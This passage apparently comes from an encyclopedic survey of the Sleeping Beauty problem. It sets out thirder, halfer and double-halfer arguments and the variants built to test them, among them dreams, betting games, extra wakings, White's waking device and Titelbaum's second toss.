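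Winkler objects that Cisewski and her co-authors calculate the probability that Beauty witnesses an event at least once during the experiment, when Beauty needs the probability that she witnesses it at a particular time. The objection is reasonable, but it also applies to Neal's calculation and to the one behind Rosenthal's step 2. It doesn't settle the answer, because the Lewisian halfer and the thirder disagree about how likely Beauty is to be in each situation now.

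Winkler himself doubts that a moment needs a label. He imagines a display in Beauty's room that counts the days since the Chicxulub asteroid impact. She reads an eleven-digit number and has no idea which day of the week it stands for, but she learns that she is conscious on that day, which she did not know before. He thinks being conscious at a given moment can be information even without the display.

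Small changes to the story can also create problems for thirders. *Titelbaum's Theory of De Se Updating and Two Versions of Sleeping Beauty* (2015) argues that Titelbaum's general theory of updating gives 1/3 for Lewis's version of the problem but 1/2 for a modified one, and that the modification is too small to justify the difference. Rosenthal does not use that theory, but he relies on the idea that small changes to the story do not change the answer.

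### Dreams and accuracy

Other thirder variants are easier to dismiss as different problems. In one by Cian Dorr, the experimenters wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so her memory of Monday returns a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. When she first wakes, she gives each combination of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. If no memory returns after a minute, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in heads becomes 1/3. Bradley replied that this Beauty could have discovered that it was Tuesday after heads, whereas the original Beauty sleeps through that day. Rosenthal's variant is less open to this reply because the dime does not affect when she is awake.

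Ackermans tries to avoid the reply by giving Beauty lucid dreams early on Monday and Tuesday, whichever way the coin lands. While dreaming, she has no new evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads is 1/2. She does not know which day it is, so some of that 1/2 belongs to heads and Tuesday. When the experimenters wake her, she rules that out, and her credence in heads falls below 1/2. If she also treats the two days as equally likely and independent of the coin, her credence in heads and Monday is 1/4 while dreaming, and her credence in heads on waking is (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

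The calculation is the same as the Peon's. Like the Peon, the dreaming Beauty might not have been about to wake, so waking gives her information. She still never learns that it is Tuesday after heads, because nobody wakes her then.

A halfer can reply that the original Beauty does not dream, or that nobody has rational credences in a dream. Ackermans points out that the usual descriptions of the problem do not rule out dreams. More importantly, remembering a dream is no evidence about the coin. If people with the same relevant evidence should have the same credences, a Beauty who dreamt and a Beauty who did not should give the same answer. That is very close to Rosenthal's axiom, so a halfer who rejects the axiom can resist both arguments.

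The dream argument also does not fit Rosenthal's wording, in which Beauty gets the drug only after tails. If the nickel landed heads, she would remember Monday's interview in her Tuesday dream, so a dreamer with no such memory could rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday. Ackermans acknowledges that the argument needs a version in which the experimenters erase her memory of Monday whether the nickel lands heads or tails, as they do in Elga's and Lewis's versions.

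Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, is a halfer who does reject the axiom. He agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports a credence of 1/3 in heads, but argues that her credence should be 1/2 anyway. He asks which policy for revising her beliefs would, judged from Sunday, make her later beliefs as accurate as possible. After tails, the policy produces the same beliefs on Monday and Tuesday, which Schwarz calls "doxastic fission". If the accuracy of the two days is added up, the best policy gives heads 1/3. Schwarz prefers to average the two, and the best policy then gives heads 1/2 and each of the two tails days 1/4, which are the Lewisian credences. The Peon faces no such fission, so he and Beauty can have equally good evidence for 1/3 and still be right to give different answers.

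Ackermans objects that the averaging includes days that should not matter. Averaging gives 1/2 if the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after tails, 1/3 if they erase her memory of Monday however the coin lands, and 3/7 if they erase her memory after every waking, although these versions differ only in what she will remember on Wednesday. Suppose instead that after tails they wake her on a million days and tell her the date on all of them except Monday and Tuesday. On those two days, averaging gives her a credence in heads of about 0.999998.

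Ackermans repairs the rule by averaging only over moments that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all these cases, but it makes her a thirder if she dreams. If the rule also counts how accurate she is after she learns that it is Monday, her credence on waking is about 0.42 on a standard measure of accuracy.

Neither form of the rule handles Rosenthal's dime well. Schwarz's averaging leaves Beauty at 1/2 when she sees the dime, which conflicts with step 2 and exposes her to the losing bets described above. Under the repaired rule, her answer depends on when she sees it. If the dime is in view as she wakes, she can tell the two tails interviews apart and should say 1/3. If the experimenters uncover it a minute later, she has already answered 1/2, and conditioning on either face doesn't change that.

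## Variants that count against thirders and against halfers

Rosenthal calls the betting argument for 1/3 "somewhat convincing", but objects that a Beauty who wins $1 on tails and loses $2 on heads at each interview breaks even on average whether or not she remembers Monday.

### Betting with and without amnesia

Suppose Beauty does remember. At a first interview she has no evidence about the nickel, so her credence in heads is 1/2 and the bet is worth (1/2)($1) − (1/2)($2) = −50 cents to her. At a second interview she knows the nickel landed tails, so her credence in heads is 0 and the bet is worth $1. In 100 runs, about 100 first interviews cost her $50 in total and about 50 second interviews earn her $50. These amounts cancel out, but neither bet is fair by itself. If she could refuse bets, she would turn down the first, accept the second and finish $50 ahead.

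Her credences likewise average (100 × 1/2 + 50 × 0) / 150 = 1/3 over the 150 interviews, though she should not say 1/3 at any of them. The average can be her credence only if the drug stops her from telling the interviews apart. She then has to give the same answer at all of them, and if she thinks she is equally likely to be in any of the 150, that answer is 1/3 by the law of total probability. So the argument needs the amnesia, even though the sums of money don't show it. It also needs the assumption that the interviews are equally likely, which halfers reject.

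Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, defines a thirder's credence in a way that accounts for the amnesia. The thirder multiplies the probability of each coin result by the number of wakings at which Beauty would have exactly her current information, then divides by the total for all results. If Beauty remembers earlier interviews, she has the information of a first interview once after heads and once after tails, so heads gets 1/2. She has the information of a second interview only after tails, so heads then gets 0. With the drug, she has the same information once after heads and twice after tails, so heads gets (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2) = 1/3.

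Some games seem to favour halfers. In one that Conitzer takes from James Shaw, Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails, and presses Left or Right each time. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she gets $100 for pressing Left every time and $200 for pressing Right every time. If she presses Left at some wakings and Right at others, she gets $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right that day. Always pressing Left is worth $250 on average and always pressing Right $200, but a thirder presses Right. On waking, she gives heads a probability of 1/5. If she assumes that she presses Left at any other wakings, pressing Left at this one is worth $160 to her and pressing Right $180. If she assumes that she presses Right at the others, Left is worth $180 and Right $200.

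Conitzer replies with a game that has no coin. Beauty wakes three times, and gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. If she assumes that she presses Right at both of the other wakings or at neither, she concludes that pressing it this time gains her $100. She therefore presses it every time and ends up with $100 instead of $200. Nobody disputes her credences in this game, so she must lose money because she cannot coordinate her choices across wakings. The same problem could explain the thirder's loss in Shaw's game.

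The problem disappears in "additive" games, where the payoffs from each waking add up and no choice affects a later waking. Conitzer proves that in these games a thirder who considers only what her present choice causes always maximises her expected total, while a halfer who reasons this way sometimes does not. Suppose that in the original experiment Left pays $3 after heads and Right pays $2 after tails. The halfer values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she presses Left and averages $1.50 per run. She would average $2 by pressing Right, because she would collect twice after tails.

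Conitzer doesn't think this settles the matter. A halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she no longer has to care about the total she would have planned for on Sunday. Frank Arntzenius, who later became a thirder, accepted in 2002 that a Beauty who bets on a credence of 1/2 can expect to lose money to a bookmaker, but he still thought 1/2 was the right credence.

### More wakings after tails

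Rosenthal extends his argument to an experiment with n interviews after tails and one after heads, and gets a probability of 1/(n + 1) for heads. An n-sided die replaces the dime. After heads, the experimenters roll it once and show Beauty the result. After tails, they show her a different face at each interview. Any given face appears at some interview with probability 1/n after heads and 1 after tails, so when Beauty sees it, her probability for heads should be (1/n) / (1/n + 1) = 1/(n + 1).

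If n is 99, the answer is 1/100. Halfers find this absurd. The coin is fair, Beauty was certain to wake, and nobody has told her anything about the result, yet she is 99% sure of tails just because the experimenters would have woken her more often after tails. By Rosenthal's formula for biased coins, q/(n − (n − 1)q), the coin would need a 99% chance of landing heads for her to think heads and tails equally likely.

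Thirders accept the figure because 100 runs contain about 50 wakings after heads and 4,950 after tails. They can also point out that Lewisian halfers get an equally extreme number later. A Lewisian halfer divides her credence of 1/2 in tails equally among 99 wakings. When she learns that this is the first waking, her credence in heads becomes (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/198) = 99/100. If the experimenters have not yet tossed the coin, she is 99% sure that a fair coin will land heads.

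| Credence in heads, with 99 wakings after tails | Thirder | Lewisian halfer | Double halfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| On waking | 1/100 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| On learning that it is the first waking | 1/2 | 99/100 | 1/2 |

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, "Extreme Sleeping Beauty", has a million wakings. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* explains that anyone who updates by conditioning has to be extremely sure of one result of the coin toss either before or after learning that it is the first waking. Bostrom (2007), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, concludes that both standard views are mistaken and proposes a "hybrid" model, a double-halfer position in which Beauty's credence stays near 1/2 throughout.

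*Sleeping Beauty should remain pure* objects that Beauty has then ruled out 99.9999% of the situations she could have been in after tails without becoming less confident of tails. *The unpresumptuous philosopher* recommends distrusting the intuition against extreme credences, because there is much more evidence for conditioning. In any case, the intuition cannot favour Lewisian halfers over thirders, because it counts against both.

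Thirders have a problem when there is no limit on the number of wakings. Suppose the experimenters toss a coin until it lands heads, and wake Beauty 2 times if this takes one toss, 4 times if it takes two, 8 times if it takes three, and so on. The probabilities of these results are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A thirder weights each result by its probability multiplied by its number of wakings, and this product is always 1. Infinitely many results would then have to be equally likely, which is impossible because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. A halfer avoids this problem by keeping the original probabilities.

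In 2010, Jacob Ross discussed experiments with an infinite expected number of wakings. A reply, *Ross on Sleeping Beauty* (2013), agrees that Ross's analysis suggests the argument for 1/3 "overgenerates", or proves too much. Thirders can restrict their rule to experiments with a finite expected number of wakings, but they then have to explain why it fails when that number is infinite.

### White's unreliable waking device

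*The generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (White 2006) challenges thirders by making each waking uncertain. The experimenters switch on a device once after heads and twice after tails, and each time it has a chance c of waking Beauty. If c is 1, this is the original problem. If c is less than 1, she might sleep through the whole experiment, so even a halfer must agree that waking gives her some evidence for tails.

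White's halfer conditions on "Beauty is awake at least once". This has probability c after heads and 2c − c² after tails, so the calculation is the one already given for a particular set of experiences, with c in place of p:

c / (c + 2c − c²) = 1 / (3 − c).

This is 1/2 when c is 1 and 2/5 when c is 1/2, and it approaches 1/3 as c approaches 0. The usual arguments for 1/3 give the same answer for every c. In Elga's argument, for example, neither the symmetry between the two days after tails nor the fairness of the coin depends on c.

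White thinks the thirder's answer cannot be right, because it stays the same whatever the value of c, the chance that each use of the device wakes Beauty. The strength of her evidence depends on c. In a more extreme version, the experimenters use the device once after heads and on 25 days after tails. If c is 0.1, Beauty's chance of waking at least once is 0.1 after heads and about 0.93 after tails. If c is 1, both chances are 1. A thirder gives heads a probability of 1/26 in both cases, while White's halfer gives it about 0.10 when c is 0.1 and 1/2 when c is 1. White doesn't identify the exact error in the thirder arguments.

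Horgan (2007), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem*, replies that White's halfer conditions on too little information. Beauty learns that the experimenters have woken her *today*, which is stronger than learning that they have woken her at least once. Horgan first sets this information aside and gives each combination of coin result and day a probability of 1/4. The probability that a given combination holds and the device wakes her today is c/4, except for heads and Tuesday, where it is 0. These probabilities add up to 3c/4, so the probability of heads given that she is woken today is (c/4) / (3c/4) = 1/3, and c cancels out.

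With c = 1/2, 400 runs contain about 100 wakings after heads and 200 after tails, so a third of the wakings follow heads. If we instead count runs with at least one waking, there are about 100 with heads and 150 with tails, which gives White's 2/5. As c falls, a larger share of the tails runs with a waking have only one, so the two results converge. White's variant is therefore a new form of the dispute over whether to count wakings or runs, and a thirder who counts wakings has no reason to expect the answer to depend on c. Rosenthal's dime also gives 1/3 for every c, since no run contains more than one heads-interview.

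But Horgan concedes that the variant is a problem for thirders like Elga, who say that Beauty gets no new information in the original problem. They can't explain why "at least once" is the wrong thing to condition on when c is less than 1. The philosopher Joel Pust raises a different objection to Horgan's own solution, that a rational person can never be uncertain whether she is conscious. If so, Beauty cannot set aside the fact that she is awake. In *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2013), Horgan and Mahtani offer another argument for 1/3 that they say avoids two of Pust's objections.

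*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) avoids the problem by using an outsider, "Prince Probability", who reasons like Neal's Prince. Before he enters Beauty's lab, he already knows that the experimenters wake her at least once, and he still gives heads a probability of 1/2. The evidence that brings him to 1/3 must therefore be something beyond that knowledge. A halfer can still deny that Beauty shares this evidence.

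White's formula can also be used against halfers. In *A challenge for halfers*, Beauty's room has a skylight, and each day's weather is equally likely to be any of n kinds, independently of the coin and of the other day's weather. If she conditions on seeing a given kind of weather at least once, the calculation is White's with 1/n in place of c. With ten kinds of weather, her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to about 0.34 whichever kind she sees. Dorr concludes that it is irrational for Beauty to keep her credence at 1/2 when she knows that whatever she is about to see will lower it.

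### Learning that it is Monday

Rosenthal has a shorter argument against 1/2, which does not use the dime. There is exactly one Monday interview however the nickel lands, so if Beauty learns that it is Monday, she should give heads 1/2. If she learns that it is Tuesday, she should give heads 0. By the law of total probability,

P(heads) = P(Monday)(1/2) + P(Tuesday)(0) = P(Monday)/2.

Beauty might be in a Tuesday interview, so P(Monday) is less than 1 and P(heads) is less than 1/2. Rosenthal does not need the exact value of P(Monday). He mentions 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 as candidates, which would make P(heads) 1/4, 1/3 or 3/8.

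Rosenthal's last candidate for the probability of Monday, 3/4, conflicts with his premise that the probability of heads given Monday is 1/2. He gets 3/4 from the Lewisian halfer's credences, which make the probability of heads given Monday 2/3, and Lewisian halfers answer him by using that value instead of 1/2. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* also notes that halfers can write their answer as a weighted average over the two days. For a Lewisian halfer, it is (3/4)(2/3) + (1/4)(0) = 1/2.

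The arithmetic is consistent, but the Lewisian halfer still has to defend the credence of 2/3. People who know the chance of an event should match their credence to it, unless they have what Lewis called "inadmissible" evidence, such as a reliable report from the future. Pust explains in *No Double-Halfer Embarrassment* that Lewis held "it is Monday" to be evidence of this kind for Beauty. It is hard to see how it could be, since the result of the toss has no influence on her Monday waking.

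Double halfers accept Rosenthal's 1/2 for Monday but deny that it has to equal Beauty's conditional probability of heads given Monday. The law of total probability applies only to that conditional probability. Winkler reports several versions of this reply. Mikaël Cozic thinks conditioning is the wrong way to update here, and Joseph Halpern distinguishes the probability of heads given that it *is* Monday from the probability given that Beauty *learns* it is Monday. Patrick Hawley instead denies that Beauty should be uncertain of the day. If she is sure it is Monday, then P(Monday)/2 is 1/2. But after tails, she will wrongly be just as sure on Tuesday that it is Monday.

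Winkler illustrates the difficulty for double halfers with a sleeping pill that works for half of the people who take it. The others wake once in the night, go back to sleep, and don't remember it in the morning. Charlie takes the pill in a room with blackout shades and wakes without knowing whether it is morning. He hopes the pill worked. If he raises the shades and sees darkness, he knows that it failed, so seeing the sun ought to be good news. A thirder's credence that it worked would rise from 1/3 to 1/2. A double halfer's would stay at 1/2, even though seeing the sun rules out the possibility that the pill failed and it is still night.

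### A second toss on Tuesday

Titelbaum's 2012 variant makes a similar difficulty more vivid. The experimenters toss the first coin on Monday, after Beauty wakes, and this toss decides whether they wake her on Tuesday. They toss a second coin on Tuesday, but its result affects nothing. When Beauty wakes, how confident should she be that *today's* toss will land heads?

Today's toss lands heads if it is Monday and the Monday toss lands heads, or if it is Tuesday and the Tuesday toss lands heads. With the usual halfer credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the probability is 1/2 + (1/4)(1/2) = 5/8. With the thirder's credences it is 1/3 + (1/3)(1/2) = 1/2. Titelbaum imagines the experimenters handing Beauty the coin and inviting her to toss it. She knows that it is fair and that its result has no effect on her present situation, yet on the halfer view she should be more than 50% confident of heads.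 Titelbaum calls this "ridiculous". This result is especially awkward for double halfers, whose main reason for rejecting Lewis's view was to avoid such credences about future tosses.

Pust, replying in 2023, accepts that halfers are committed to a figure above 1/2, but argues that the known chances do not clearly support 1/2 either. Beauty also knows the chances for the experiment as a whole:

- With probability 1/2, she is awake on only one day and that day's toss lands heads.
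- With probability 1/4, she is awake on both days and one toss lands heads and the other tails.
- With probability 1/4, she is awake on both days and both tosses land tails.

Today's toss is certain to land heads in the first case and certain not to in the third. In the second case, if she thinks that today's toss is equally likely to be either of the two, it lands heads with probability 1/2. The total probability of heads is 1/2 + (1/4)(1/2) = 5/8.

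One set of known chances leads to 1/2 and another leads to 5/8. When such inferences conflict, the standard rule is to rely on the more specific description of the situation. Pust argues that neither is more specific here, because one describes a toss within an experiment and the other describes an experiment. The inferences therefore cancel out, and Beauty can't determine what to believe from the chances alone. Pust concludes only that double halfers have no more reason to be embarrassed than thirders, not that 5/8 is correct. The defence does not extend to the Lewisian halfer's 2/3 in the original problem, since no chances support that figure.

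Ackermans replied in 2025 that thirders don't need an inference from chances, because they have other arguments for their view, whereas Titelbaum thinks double halfers do need one. Two inferences can also conflict without both failing. Pust's second inference starts with a 1/2 chance that the Monday toss lands heads and sets Beauty's credence after she wakes to match, which is the halfer's answer to the original problem.

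Ackermans argues that this inference fails because Beauty has inadmissible evidence about the Monday toss. She knows that she is awake today, so either that toss lands tails or today is Monday. Learning "A or B" raises the probability of A if A was uncertain and "A or B" was not already certain. Her being awake is therefore evidence for tails on the Monday toss. Ackermans again uses a dream as a state in which Beauty is not yet certain that she is awake today. Pust could object that nobody can condition on information about what day it is "today". Ackermans replies that a fact can be relevant evidence without anyone learning it and updating on it, as long as rational people who have the evidence should hold different credences from those who lack it.

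On this view, double halfers are wrong about which toss Beauty's knowledge is relevant to. They have to treat it as irrelevant to the Monday toss, which helps determine whether she is awake, and as relevant to today's toss, even though she could be holding the coin.

Double halfers face a further problem, which does not depend on any theory of chance. They give today's toss a 1/2 chance of landing heads if Beauty learns that it is Monday, and also if she learns that it is Tuesday, but a 5/8 chance before she learns the day. This violates the Sure-Thing Principle that Button and colleagues defend. A Lewisian halfer would say 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday, which is consistent with 5/8 beforehand because (3/4)(2/3) + (1/4)(1/2) = 5/8. A thirder says 1/2 in all three cases.
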